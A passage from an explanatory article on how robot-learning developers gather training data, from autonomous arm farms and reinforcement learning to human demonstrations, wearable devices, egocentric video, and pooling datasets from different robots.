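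Google's arm farm, a row of similar arms working in parallel, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. About half of the attempts used random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time depending on the objects. The rest used the latest trained network, which Levine and colleagues updated four times. By the end, the success rate was around 70%, even though the software made one decision in ten at random to keep exploring.

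The Google network predicted whether moving the gripper in a given direction and then closing it would grasp an object. It repeated the prediction two to five times a second, so the arm could follow an object that moved. When the arms emptied a bin of unfamiliar objects, 17.5% of the first 30 grasps failed. The failure rate was 33.7% for a version that looked once and then moved, and 50.8% for a hand-designed system with a depth camera.

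QT-Opt added planning over several movements. Its network estimates a Q-value for each possible next movement, which is the total reward the robot can expect by the end of the attempt if it makes that movement now. The reward was 1 for a successful lift and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 for each step to discourage slow attempts. The software scores 64 random movements, samples another 64 similar to the best six, and uses the results to choose one. Because the reward depends on the whole attempt, a movement that grasps nothing can still have a high Q-value. The robots learned to push objects apart before grasping and to knock over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down.

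Kalashnikov and colleagues started collecting data for QT-Opt with a scripted policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, and switched to the learned policy when it reached 50%. Staff replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends. Training on the 580,000 stored grasps gave 87% success on new objects. Another 28,000 grasps, collected with the policy as it trained, raised this to 96%. Less than 5% more data therefore removed over two-thirds of the failures, probably because the new grasps came from the policy's current mistakes and so corrected movements that it wrongly rated as promising.

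MT-Opt then tried to reduce the data collection needed per task by reusing episodes across tasks. If a robot tries to lift any object and happens to lift a carrot, the episode is also a success for "lift the carrot" and a failure for "lift the sausage". The team used the success classifier to relabel stored episodes, but shared them only between similar tasks. Sharing every episode with every task made the policy worse, because irrelevant failures far outnumbered the useful ones.

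The failures were useful for training. A policy trained on 16,600 episodes of lifting a sausage, 12,000 of them successful, succeeded only 3% of the time. The shared policy, which trained on the same successes plus failures from other tasks, succeeded 39% of the time. In many of those failures, the robot had lifted the wrong object. Demonstrations contain few such failures because operators rarely pick up the wrong object.

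Each MT-Opt episode took about 25 seconds including the reset, so seven robots could record about 23,000 a day. At that rate, 800,000 episodes would take about 35 days, but the project took 16 months. The pandemic interrupted it, the robots moved to another laboratory, and the team was still developing its tasks and training methods. Multiplying the robots' best daily rate by the project's length would have overestimated the amount of data about 14 times.

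### Why developers turned to demonstrations

The arm farms made many attempts at a narrow range of tasks, and running them longer with the same bins would not have widened that range. Of MT-Opt's 800,000 episodes, 635,000 were attempts to lift any object, while most of the specific tasks had between 4,000 and 11,000. The objects were mainly plastic food in a pair of bins. Levine and colleagues had trained only on flat surfaces with a gripper pointing straight down, and they warned that their policy probably wouldn't work on shelves or in narrow compartments.

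Random practice also becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If a task has four steps and a random movement completes each step 10% of the time, all four succeed in one attempt out of 10,000. At 25 seconds per attempt, the robot needs about 69 hours on average to record one success, while an operator could demonstrate the task in a minute or two. MT-Opt reduced this problem by learning easy tasks first and using them to get occasional successes at harder ones. That works when the easy task is part of the harder one, as lifting is part of placing, but few of the movements needed to fold a shirt are useful tasks by themselves.

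Success signals added labelling work. MT-Opt needed about 5,000 labelled images for each of its 12 tasks, or about 60,000 in total, and a general-purpose robot might need to learn hundreds of tasks. The classifier also used only an image of the final scene, which can show whether a carrot is on the plate but not whether a screw is tight enough or whether the robot nearly broke a glass on the way.

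Demonstrations avoid both problems. An operator can do the task without first searching for movements that work, and knows whether it succeeded. A policy can then imitate the recording without any reward. Google therefore had operators with remote controls collect its next large dataset, for RT-1 in 2022. Ahn and colleagues later wrote that demonstrations are often far more diverse and valuable for learning skills than autonomous data, but are limited by the number of people available.

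The objections to practice therefore applied mainly to robots that started from almost nothing. Once MT-Opt had a lot of experience, it learned some new tasks quickly. After less than a day of collection on seven robots, it could lift a cloth 70% of the time and cover an object with it 44% of the time. A policy trained only on the new attempts succeeded 33% of the time at lifting and 5% at covering. The robots needed a reasonable starting policy, which demonstrations could now provide with less effort than months of random grasping.

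### Language models as task planners

AutoRT tried to fix the narrowness by sending robots, each with one arm on a wheeled base, into offices, kitchens and cafeterias in four buildings. The robots drove towards places where earlier mapping had found objects, and language models generated tasks for whatever was in view of the cameras. The team could start collecting in a new building within a day, because the only setting they had to change was the boundary of the area where the robots could drive.

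The dataset has more than 6,650 different instructions. It was more varied than RT-1's dataset by a measure that compares images with those already collected. But a robot in an office mostly sees office supplies, so the team had to scatter toys, cans and other objects around the rooms and swap them daily. In one trial, the robot announced a variety score after each episode, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the score. The resulting scenes had tilted tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs.

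Variety in the instructions didn't guarantee variety in the movements. Ahn and colleagues used three ways of attempting a task:

| Who or what controlled the robot | Episodes | Success rate | Approximate successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2, a trained robot policy | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

About 95% of the episodes came from a program that lowered the gripper to an object, closed it and lifted. The language model could propose any object in the room, but the program could only try to pick it up. RT-2 had more skills, but the team ran it less because it failed so often in these unfamiliar rooms. Operators provided 4% of the episodes and 14% of the successes, and their movements were much more varied. Language models could largely handle thinking up tasks, but there were still too few policies that could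 carry them out.

To test whether the data helped, Ahn and colleagues trained RT-1 further on an even mixture of its original data and the new episodes. Its success at picking objects from different heights rose from 0 of 24 attempts to 3 of 24, and at wiping from 1 of 10 to 3 of 10. With only the operators' episodes added, picking stayed at 0 and wiping reached 2 of 10. This is only weak evidence that the scripted episodes helped, because differences of one to three successes could easily be due to chance.

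Working among people also slowed collection down. Over about 150 working days, the fleet averaged roughly 500 episodes a day, compared with the 23,000 that MT-Opt's seven fixed arms could record when everything ran. In rooms without barriers, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. The written rules reduced dangerous proposals but didn't eliminate them. In scenes set up with sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people, 15% of the proposals that passed a basic check were safe and feasible when the language models had no rules. That share rose to 83% when the models followed the rules both in proposing tasks and in checking them.

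### Practice with a trained policy

By 2025 developers had policies that could already do a complex task some of the time, which the arm farms had lacked. Amin and colleagues first train Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from several kinds of robot. They then train it on demonstrations of one task, such as assembling a box, and let it practise.

The RECAP method repeats three steps. First, the robot attempts the task, during which an expert may take over to correct mistakes, and people label each episode with its outcome. Engineers then retrain the value function on all the data so far, including the old demonstrations. Finally, they use the value function to label individual actions as better or worse than expected, and retrain the policy with those labels.

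The label depends on the action's advantage, which compares the value function's estimates before and after a stretch of N steps:

advantage = rewards over the N steps + new value − old value

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, so its value is −1,000 when it has an estimated 1,000 steps to go. After 50 steps of folding a box, the estimate falls to 900 steps. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it had crushed a flap and the estimate had risen to 1,200, the advantage would be −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250. The actual system scales these values to lie between −1 and 0, but the comparison is the same.

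RECAP turns the advantage into a good-or-bad label and gives it to the policy as an extra input during training. The label distinguishes skilful actions from clumsy ones, so the policy can learn from both. When the robot is at work, the software sets the label to "good". Older methods that copy only the best actions discard or heavily discount much of the data, which is wasteful when robot time is expensive. The waste mattered less on an arm farm, where an attempt took 25 seconds, than it does for a policy that makes espresso, which can't practise nearly as often.

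RECAP still needs people to judge success, but labelling the outcome of a five-minute episode may take only a few seconds, while demonstrating it takes five minutes or more. RECAP therefore saves labour even without an automatic success test, as long as the robot can reset the task itself or a person can reset it quickly.

Physical Intelligence reports that, on some of the company's hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput (the number of tasks completed in a given time) and roughly halved the failure rate. Halving failures doubles successes only if the policy had been failing two-thirds of the time. If it had been failing 20% of the time, successes would rise from 80 to 90 per hundred attempts, or by an eighth. So for a policy that was already fairly reliable, most of the gain must have come from faster work, which is hard to learn by imitating slow operators.

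The company also reports that the policy ran an espresso machine for 13 hours, and that it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These results are good evidence that practice can make a policy reliable enough for long shifts. But they concern policies specialised for one task at a time, so they don't show that practising espresso makes a robot better at laundry.

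Practice also suits precision insertion, such as pushing a plug into a socket. Success is fairly clear because the part is either in place or it isn't, and the useful corrections can be too small for an operator to make well by remote control. Whether practice is cheaper than collecting more demonstrations depends on how many attempts the robots make and how often people have to help.

### How many robots one person can supervise

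The labour saved depends on how often robots need rescuing. Suppose a robot runs for 15 minutes on average before it drops something out of reach, jams or triggers a safety stop, and a supervisor needs two minutes to get it going again. That is four rescues per hour of running. If rescues never overlap until the supervisor runs out of time, the results for one hour are:

| Robots | Rescues | Supervisor's busy time | Total running time | Paid time per robot-hour of running |
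|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 minutes | 0.9 hours | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 17.6 | 35 minutes | 4.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 30 | 60 minutes | 7.5 hours | 8 minutes |

With one robot, autonomous collection saves no labour, because the supervisor is idle for 53 minutes of each hour. Five robots use the supervisor's time much better, though two will sometimes stop at once. If stops come at random and rescue times vary widely, these overlaps reduce the five robots' combined running time in each hour from 4.4 hours to about 4.1.

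Twenty robots would need about 71 rescues an hour, but the supervisor can make only 30. Each robot therefore runs for about 22 minutes an hour and spends most of the hour waiting. Output stops growing at about nine robots, so the other 11 add almost nothing. A better policy would help far more than extra robots. If the robots needed two rescues per running hour instead of four, the same supervisor could keep 15 running.

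Running time also overstates the gain if most attempts fail. At the 21% success rate of AutoRT's scripted program, the five robots' 4.4 hours of attempts would include about 0.9 hours of successful ones. One operator with an 82% success rate who recorded for the full hour would produce about 0.8 hours, with more varied movements, so five robots and a supervisor would barely outperform one robot and an operator. At QT-Opt's 96% success rate, the five robots would produce 4.2 hours of successful attempts.

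In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight fixed ones, which were easier to watch because they moved less. Between other duties, the supervisors also recorded demonstrations by steering a robot themselves, and they couldn't help the other robots while doing so. Ahn and colleagues gave priority to the demonstrations, even if autonomous robots had to wait longer for help. They set the share of human-controlled episodes according to staffing, keeping it below a third when each person supervised three robots.

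RECAP's corrections take more of a supervisor's attention, because the expert has to notice a mistake while the robot is making it and decide when to take over. Someone who arrives five minutes later can restart the robot but can't record how to save the attempt. While collecting corrections, a developer may therefore need close to one person per robot, as in teleoperation. Each person can again supervise more robots when the robots practise without corrections and people only label outcomes and restart robots that have stopped.

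## Recording people instead of robots

The methods described so far all need a robot for every hour of recording. People can do most of the same tasks with their own hands, usually faster, and in places where nobody would install a robot, such as a busy bakery. But the policy then has to learn what a robot should do from a recording of what a person did. Developers make this easier either by having people work with a copy of the robot's hand or by filming bare hands and using software to estimate their movements.

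### Working with a copy of the robot's hand

The best-known device is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Chi, Xu and colleagues presented in 2024. It is a gripper on a handle, with a trigger that closes the fingers and a wide-angle camera mounted close behind them. The robot has the same kind of fingers and a camera in the same position, so a picture taken while a person picks up a mug looks much like the picture the robot will have when it tries. Turning the person's work into training data takes four steps:

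1. The person does the task with the gripper, for example putting a mug on a saucer, while the camera films and a motion sensor measures turns and accelerations.
2. Software compares successive pictures, combines them with the sensor's readings, and works out the gripper's path through the room. It reads from the same pictures how far the fingers are open.
3. The path becomes a series of action labels. Each gives the next position relative to the current one, such as 4 centimetres forward and 1 down, because the robot will start from a different place.
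4. When the policy runs, another program calculates the joint angles that bring the robot's gripper to each position. Engineers call this calculation inverse kinematics.

The last step, the conversion to joint movements, can go wrong without anyone noticing during recording. A robot arm with seven joints can usually hold its gripper in the same position with the elbow high or low, and the recording doesn't show which is better. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SuperSuit* that the conversion determines which joint movements the policy learns. The policy therefore learns any mistake in the conversion, and more recordings won't average it out.

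For robot hands with several fingers, developers use a worn device instead of a handheld one. DexUMI is an exoskeleton that fits over the person's hand and restricts it to movements the robot hand can make. Generalist AI, an American robotics company, has the largest reported data collection from devices of this general kind. It describes them only as low-cost wearable devices, but it also reported in its April 2026 announcement of the GEN-1 model that it had shipped thousands of "robot hands" to new regions to record activities there.

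The company sees an advantage in movement quality as well as price. A person holding a gripper works without the delay of remote control and feels the resistance of a lid or drawer through the handle, so the recordings contain movements at normal working speed.

### Filming bare hands

Egocentric video requires less equipment. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai uses a camera that weighs under 45 grams and attaches magnetically to a mount on the head, chest or wrist. Two of these cameras can record from slightly different positions, which helps software estimate depth.

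The software first finds the hands in each picture and estimates the 3D position of every finger joint. NVIDIA has released a model for this called EgoHand. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes EgoHand and a second tool that turns human video into demonstrations by a simulated robot. The software also has to separate the hands' movement from the head's. If the wearer's head turns by one degree and the software misses it, a still hand half a metre away seems to move by almost 9 millimetres.

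The next step is retargeting, which converts a human movement into a robot's. The wrist's position can set the position of the end of the robot's arm, and the distance between thumb and index finger can set the opening of a simple gripper. A robot hand with five fingers needs a match for each finger joint, and its proportions are never quite the same as a human hand's. A program then checks whether the robot can reach the resulting positions fast enough. Annotators or a captioning model add descriptions such as "lifts the lid" to specific moments so developers can find relevant examples.

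The accuracy that developers need depends on the task. *World In Your Hands* (2025), a dataset of more than 1,000 hours from settings such as factories, supermarkets and hotels, reports centimetre-level accuracy for its motion data with no cameras other than those the person wears. An error of a centimetre hardly matters when a robot moves a towel, but it matters when the robot inserts a USB plug, which is about half a centimetre high.

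Some developers skip the retargeting. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of videos of skilled work, has no action labels. It lists three established ways to train on such video. A developer can mix the video with a small robot dataset, train on the video first and the robot data second, or use the video only to train the part of the model that interprets images. With the first two methods, the model can learn how a scene changes from the video and which commands produce those changes from the robot data.

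NVIDIA's GR00T 2, introduced in November 2026, predicts the next seconds of video together with the movements that will produce them. Small add-on modules then convert this general plan into motor commands for a particular robot, according to a Russian press report, *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). Even a video with poor estimates of the hand's movement can train the part of the model that predicts how a towel folds or a liquid pours.

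### What the recordings leave out

The two methods lose different things:

| | Copy of the robot's hand | Bare hands on video |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The person feels it, but the device needs extra sensors to record it | Missing |
| Touch | Missing without sensors in the fingers | Missing, and the hand often hides the point of contact |
| Joint limits | The gripper matches, the arm usually doesn't | Neither matches |
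| Exact motion | Tracked at the gripper | Estimated from pictures, with guesses for hidden fingers |
| Appearance | Close to what the robot will see | Human hands where the robot's will be |

Force is the hardest missing information to replace. In ALOHA, the follower arm's lag reveals the force, but a handheld gripper has no follower arm. If someone pushes a jammed drawer gently and then hard, the gripper stays in the same place both times, so the two recordings can look identical. UMI-FT, a variant of the handheld gripper, adds force sensors, which make each device more expensive and more delicate.

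Without touch data, a policy also has trouble detecting that a task is unfinished. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that GR00T 2's developers admit the model takes no direct touch data and sometimes misses a half-turned screw. A person would feel that the screw was loose, but on video it may differ from a tight one by less than a millimetre.

A person's body can also move in ways a robot can't. Someone reaching behind a jar bends the wrist and leans the shoulder forward, while a robot arm bolted to a table may be unable to reach the same point. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, notes that human video can't show joint torque, touch, or the motor limits of a particular wrist or gripper. Hand tracking makes it possible to translate a person's movements into a robot's, but someone still has to decide what the robot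 does when it can't make the same movement.

Hand tracking is least accurate during delicate tasks. Rick Zhuang, who works on NVIDIA's video models, told Shao that recognising an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool, especially when the camera moves and objects are partly hidden. Developers therefore ask Memories.ai for views from the wrist, which can show when a hand touches an object even if a head camera misses the contact.

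### The large collections

Collections can grow much faster without a robot at every station. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, collected in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces and growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. That weekly rate is about 20 times what the Wuhan training centre produces in a five-day week. By April 2026 the company reported over half a million hours. The two totals are consistent, since 22 weeks at 10,000 hours a week would bring the first to 490,000.

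Generalist AI also reports that it trained the base versions of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data. This seems to conflict with its statement in November that the data came from "data collection devices and robots". Both could be true if the robots' recordings were used only in post-training. Nobody outside the company has counted the hours of data or checked what they contain.

| Collection | What it records | Reported hours |
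|---|---|---:|
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | People using wearable devices | over 500,000 |
| Human-1M, from NVIDIA | Head-camera video with head and hand tracking | 1 million, of which 100,000 are open |
| Memories.ai | Video from the head, chest or wrist | over 1 million |
| Egocentric-100K, from Build AI | Head-camera video of manual labour | 100,405 |
| EgoSuite-Open100K, from Lightwheel AI | Head-camera video with 3D hand positions | 90,000 planned |
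| *World In Your Hands* | Video, depth, hand and wrist movements | over 1,000 |

Outside researchers can inspect some of this data. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours under a licence that allows commercial use, and O'Shei reports that the company is keeping the other 900,000 to itself. He estimates that collecting a million hours by teleoperation would take decades. That is right for a single site, since Wuhan would need 40 years at 25,000 hours a year. But 64 centres with the same output would need less than eight months, so the cost of robots and operators is a bigger obstacle than time.

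An hour in one collection can contain far less information than an hour in another. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* has no sound, one camera per worker and pictures of 456 by 256 pixels. If the lens takes in 120 degrees across those 456 pixels, each pixel covers over 2 millimetres at half a metre, and a fingertip is about six pixels wide. That is enough to see that someone is sewing, but probably not how they guide the needle. Lightwheel AI's *EgoSuite-Open100K* includes 3D hand positions with every episode, and full-body positions for 10,000 of its planned hours. Lightwheel offers the same episodes in two file formats and warns users not to count them twice.

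Other companies have announced efforts that are harder to measure. The humanoid maker Figure pays people through its Index app to record everyday tasks for its Helix models. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data, ten times the size of NVIDIA's full collection. That target shows how much JD.com is willing to spend, but it doesn't yet give developers data to train on.

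### How much robot data remains in the mixture

GR00T 2 shows how one developer combines these sources. Infobae gives the hours NVIDIA used for pretraining:

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video from cameras on people's heads | 402,730 | 92.3% |
| Handheld grippers | 10,184 | 2.3% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5.4% |

The total of 436,414 hours is almost 14 times the roughly 32,000 hours of robot and human recordings that NVIDIA used for the earlier GR00T 1.7, which also had about 8,000 hours of simulation. Nearly all of the growth is human video, because the new model's 23,500 robot hours are fewer than the old model's combined total.

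However, 23,500 hours of teleoperation is more than six times the size of ABC-130K, the large open dataset recorded on $8,000 stations, and Wuhan would need most of a year to produce it. Its share is small only because there is so much human video. Hours also don't determine how often the model trains on each source. If NVIDIA's engineers repeated each robot recording five times for every pass through the human video, robot recordings would make up about 22% of the training examples instead of 5%.

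NVIDIA's model was also trained on fewer than half of the million hours that O'Shei reports for the company's collection. The engineers may have rejected much of the video, or training may have started before all of it arrived.

### A direct comparison on one robot

Comparisons between companies' models are weak evidence about the data, because the robots, tasks and training methods also differ. Chen and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the company TARS Robotics, kept these the same. Their SuperSuit is a 3.2-kilogram exoskeleton whose arm joints line up with those of a two-armed wheeled robot. The wearer can use it to control the robot, or do the task directly with the robot switched off. Both methods produce the same 22 values at each step: 14 for the arms, two for the grippers, three for the torso and three for the wheeled base.

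The matching joints remove the need for inverse kinematics, but the researchers still had to correct for the wearer's sway. A person standing still sways slightly, and the tracker above the wearer's head records this as movement of the base, so the software ignores velocities below a threshold. Without this filter, the success rate at stacking crates was 30% instead of 40%, but the difference is only two attempts out of 20 and could be chance.

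How the team expressed the arm movements mattered much more. If a joint sensor on the suit reads 2 degrees too high, every recorded joint angle is wrong by 2 degrees. Chen and colleagues instead store the change from the current angle:

change = commanded angle a few steps ahead − current angle

The 2 degrees appear in both terms and cancel. Policies trained on these changes stacked crates in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 1 of 20 for those trained on absolute angles. The suit's plastic parts also bend under load, but that error doesn't cancel because it varies with the weight and the wearer's posture.

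An operator recorded 32.5 crate-stacking episodes an hour in the suit alone and 13.2 when controlling the robot, including failed attempts and resets. The researchers then trained policies on different mixtures, each tested on the real robot:

| Episodes with the robot | Episodes with the suit alone | Collection time | Robot time | Successes in 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 110 | 0 | 8.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 8 |
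| 10 | 100 | 3.8 hours | 0.8 hours | 8 |
| 210 | 0 | 15.9 hours | 15.9 hours | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 6.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 11 |
| 410 | 0 | 31.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 15 |
| 10 | 400 | 13.1 hours | 0.8 hours | 13 |

With 410 episodes, the mostly robot-free set took about 13 hours to collect, compared with 31 for the fully teleoperated set, and the policy trained on it succeeded 13 times in 20 attempts, compared with 15. Twenty attempts are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Thirteen hours of teleoperation would yield about 172 episodes, and a policy trained on them would presumably succeed between 8 and 12 times. For the same operator time, the suit's gain is therefore modest, and could be as small as one success in 20. The gain in robot time is much larger, because in the 31 hours needed for a fully teleoperated set, one robot could supply the teleoperated episodes for about 40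 mostly robot-free sets.

The ten episodes with the robot were essential. Policies trained only on recordings from the suit succeeded in 35% of attempts at picking and placing, 10% at collecting blocks and 5% at stacking crates. Policies trained only on the ten robot episodes succeeded in 10%, 0% and 0%. Combining those ten with 100 suit episodes raised the rates to 85%, 60% and 40%, within five percentage points of full teleoperation. Chen and colleagues can't say which part of the robot episodes the policy needed. Only those episodes showed the robot's arms or included its contact with the objects.

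All the timings come from one operator with about 1,000 hours of experience, and each policy comes from one training run. The researchers also chose the best of three saved versions of each policy, which favours all the mixtures, but not necessarily equally. The result is good evidence for a robot and a suit with matching joints, but weaker evidence for bare-hand video, where the software has to estimate everything the suit measures.

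### Levine's objection and the companies' reply

Sergey Levine made the main case against relying on such data in a 2025 essay, "Sporks of AGI". His Google team ran one of the early arm farms, and he later co-founded Physical Intelligence. A spork combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job well. Levine applies the term to simulation, human video and handheld grippers because they are meant to give the benefits of large-scale training without large-scale robot data.

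To connect the substitute to the robot, he argues, somebody has to decide which robot movement corresponds to a human one, and that decision limits what the policy can learn. A movement is useful for training only if the substitute can show it and the robot can make it. The policy also has to treat the substitute's situation and the robot's as the same. If it can tell a human hand from a gripper, it may learn to act one way for pictures with hands and another for pictures with grippers, and little of what it learns from the substitute will carry over to the robot.

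Levine expects the last condition to become harder to meet as models improve, because stronger models are better at detecting differences. A developer can hide the differences, for example by painting over the hands or using only a close-up camera, but this removes useful information, such as where the other arm is. He concludes that robots' own experience should be the main source of data, with human video as a supplement that provides "a source of knowledge about what can happen in the real world" (quoted by Shao).

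Generalist AI's results most directly challenge Levine's fear that the overlap between robots and recordings of people is narrow. GEN-1 had no robot data in pretraining, so it learned the task and the robot's body at the same time, from about one hour of robot data per task. The company reports that it averaged 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. If the overlap were that narrow, pretraining on people should have helped much less.

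The comparison between 19% and 64% is better evidence than the later rise to 99%, which also involved reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes in how the model runs. The company calls GEN-1 a system for this reason. The company also chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it acknowledges that other tasks it tried don't reach 99%. Its devices reduce the problem that Levine describes if they make a person's hand look and move like a robot's, so success with them doesn't show that recording bare hands works as well.

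NVIDIA's results fill part of that gap. The Russian report describes tests in which success on the company's Dexter robot rose from 50% to 70% as the share of human video used rose from 0 to 100%. GR00T 2 learned four laboratory procedures from video recorded by cameras on a person's head and wrists, without any teleoperated demonstrations of them. This is the kind of transfer Levine doubts, although the model already had thousands of hours of other robot data it could use to connect human movements to a robot's.

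Levine's claim about stronger models has less support so far. GEN-0's larger versions kept improving with more data after a small version had stopped, which suggests that greater capacity helps a model use recordings of people, though this may change with far larger models. In the SuperSuit experiment, policies trained only on the suit's recordings did badly, as the objection predicts. But adding ten robot episodes made up most of the shortfall, so a small amount of robot data can be enough to connect recordings of people to the robot.

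The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests. Physical Intelligence has tested mixtures of human video and teleoperation, and Generalist AI still needs robot data for each task. They disagree about which source should provide most of the hours. The most useful test would give two teams equal budgets, one for extra robot hours and the other for extra human hours, and then train the same model on each dataset. NVIDIA's comparison added human video to a model's training data but didn't test it against robot data of equal cost. *HumanScale* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human video can outperform real-robot data for pretraining. Even if that holds generally, a policy that has to push in a plug still needs to learn after pretraining how that particular robot's fingers respond.

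### Pay, rejected footage and consent

When a project doesn't need a robot for every recording, its output depends on how many people will record, for how long and at what price. Workers in Build AI's collection contributed an average of 7.06 hours each, so 100,405 hours requires about 14,200 people. At the same average, JD.com's 10 million hours would take 1.4 million people. A company can reduce that number by having each person record for longer, but it then gets more recordings of the same kitchen or workbench.

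Memories.ai claims to have recorded over 1 million hours in its platform's first month of testing. That would have taken nearly 17,000 people filming two hours a day. The company has raised $16 million in total, so even if it had spent everything on contributors, it could have paid them at most $16 an hour on average, unless money from customers covered part of the cost. It also has to pay for staff and cameras, so the real average was probably well below that. Its next target is more than 10 million hours by March 2027, for which the same funds would cover less than $1.60 an hour. To reach it, the company will have to find large customers, raise more money or pay contributors very little.

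Rejected footage lowers the pay further if the company pays only for what it accepts. Suppose it offers $10 for each accepted hour and rejects 40% of submissions because hands left the picture or the lighting was poor. Contributors then earn $6 for each hour of filming, and less once setup and uploading time is counted, which discourages new contributors. If the company instead pays for every submitted hour, it has to buy 1.67 hours of filming for each hour it can use, and people have little reason to film carefully.

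A simple check can detect missing hands, but not whether the footage is useful for training a model. Generalist AI compared eight pretraining datasets from its collection partners, ranging from recordings of set tasks to recordings of people doing whatever they liked. On tests of dexterity, pretraining on the worst dataset led to about 5% more prediction error than pretraining on the best. The company uses such comparisons to tell partners what to record and how. It may therefore reject work it would have accepted a month earlier, even if the contributor is just as skilled as before.

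Labeling the recordings is another expense. Zhuang told Shao that human review is essential when movements are subtle or the boundary between two actions is unclear. SuperSuit's wearers describe their work aloud as they do it, and software uses their words to propose where each step begins and ends. A person needed 15 seconds on average to correct the proposed labels for an episode, compared with 37 seconds to label one by hand. This works well for one operator in a laboratory, but in a shop or shared workshop, a person talking all day would disturb colleagues, and the microphone would record their voices too.

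Consent is difficult because the person who agrees to the recording isn't the only one in it. Shao notes that the footage can capture coworkers and passers-by. A contributor who films a dinner at home may record children, medicine on a shelf or an address on an envelope. Blurring faces doesn't hide the medicine or the address. Build AI leaves out sound, which protects conversations but removes useful information, such as the click of a plug.

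If an employer asks staff to wear cameras, some may agree because they fear for their jobs. The footage could also help managers monitor them, and it may later train robots to do the same work. A separate payment and a real option to refuse would make consent more meaningful, but would also reduce the number of hours recorded. Withdrawing consent is even harder, because a company can delete a worker's videos but can't easily remove what a trained model learned from them, and it can't recall copies of a dataset that has been opened for download.

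These limits are strictest for the footage that developers most want. Memories.ai's chief executive, Shawn Shen, told Shao that the company's customers increasingly ask for a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles. A person folding towels alone at home can give permission for almost everything in the picture, but when a nurse, a cook in a busy kitchen or a mechanic in a customer's house is recorded, the employer, the customers and sometimes the law have to allow it too.

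## Pooling data from different robots

Cross-embodiment pooling trains a model on recordings that laboratories have already made with different robots, so it takes no further robot time. But engineers first have to make the recordings compatible, which involves much more than merging the files.

### Why the same number can mean different movements

An action value of 0.1 has no fixed meaning across robot datasets, whereas a word like "cup" means much the same thing in every document. The value may be a joint angle in radians in one dataset, a speed in metres per second in another, and a distance in metres in a third. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled datasets whose action values stood for absolute positions, relative positions or velocities, depending on how each laboratory controlled its robot. The datasets also used different coordinate frames, which fix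 where zero is and which way the axes point. If one laboratory's x axis points away from the robot and another's points to its left, the same command moves one gripper forwards and the other sideways.

Datasets from the same robot model can use different joint-angle conventions. Alibaba's Qwen team found this when it checked open datasets before training on them, as Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*. The team used the recorded joint angles to calculate where each gripper should be, then compared the result with the position in the file.

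A command should come before the movement it produces, or at the same time, but unsynchronized clocks can reverse the order in the recorded data. In one set of recordings from UR arms, 81% of episodes failed a check for the correct order, and the team excluded them.

### Making two arms compatible

Suppose a laboratory wants to pool data from a six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm. Each file lists the joint angles and then the gripper opening, so the first arm has seven values per step and the second has eight. If the seventh value is 0.8, the gripper is 80% open on the first arm, but on the second arm the wrist is at an angle of 0.8 radians (46 degrees). A model that trains on the raw lists has to use the same output for gripper opening on one arm and wrist angle on the other.

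A shared action format removes this conflict. The engineers can describe the movement of the gripper instead of the joints, with three values for position, three for rotation and one for the opening, so each action has seven values on both arms. If the engineers also align the two coordinate frames, moving the gripper one centimetre forwards is (0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) plus the opening value on either arm. Each arm's software then calculates the joint angles.

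Normalisation rescales the values so that each robot's usual movements fill the same range:

normalised value = 2 × (value − low) / (high − low) − 1

Yuan and colleagues set "low" and "high" so that 98% of the recorded values lie between them. If the six-joint arm usually moves between −3 and 3 centimetres per step, a one-centimetre movement becomes 0.33. If the seven-joint arm usually moves between −1 and 1, the same movement becomes 1. This scaling prevents the arm with larger numbers from dominating training, but the same physical movement now has two values, so the model needs information about which arm it controls to output the right one.

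Padding is useful when the engineers want to keep the joint angles. They make a template with seven joint slots and a gripper slot, and put a zero where the shorter arm has no joint:

| Arm | Joints 1 to 6 | Joint 7 | Gripper | Values that count in training |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Six joints | commands | 0 | command | 7 |
| Seven joints | commands | command | command | 8 |

If the zero counted in training, the model would soon predict it perfectly, and the six-joint arm's average error would look smaller than it is. The training program therefore uses a mask to skip that slot. Even then, the same slot can hold different joints on different arms. The elbow is typically the third joint on a six-joint arm and the fourth on a seven-joint arm.

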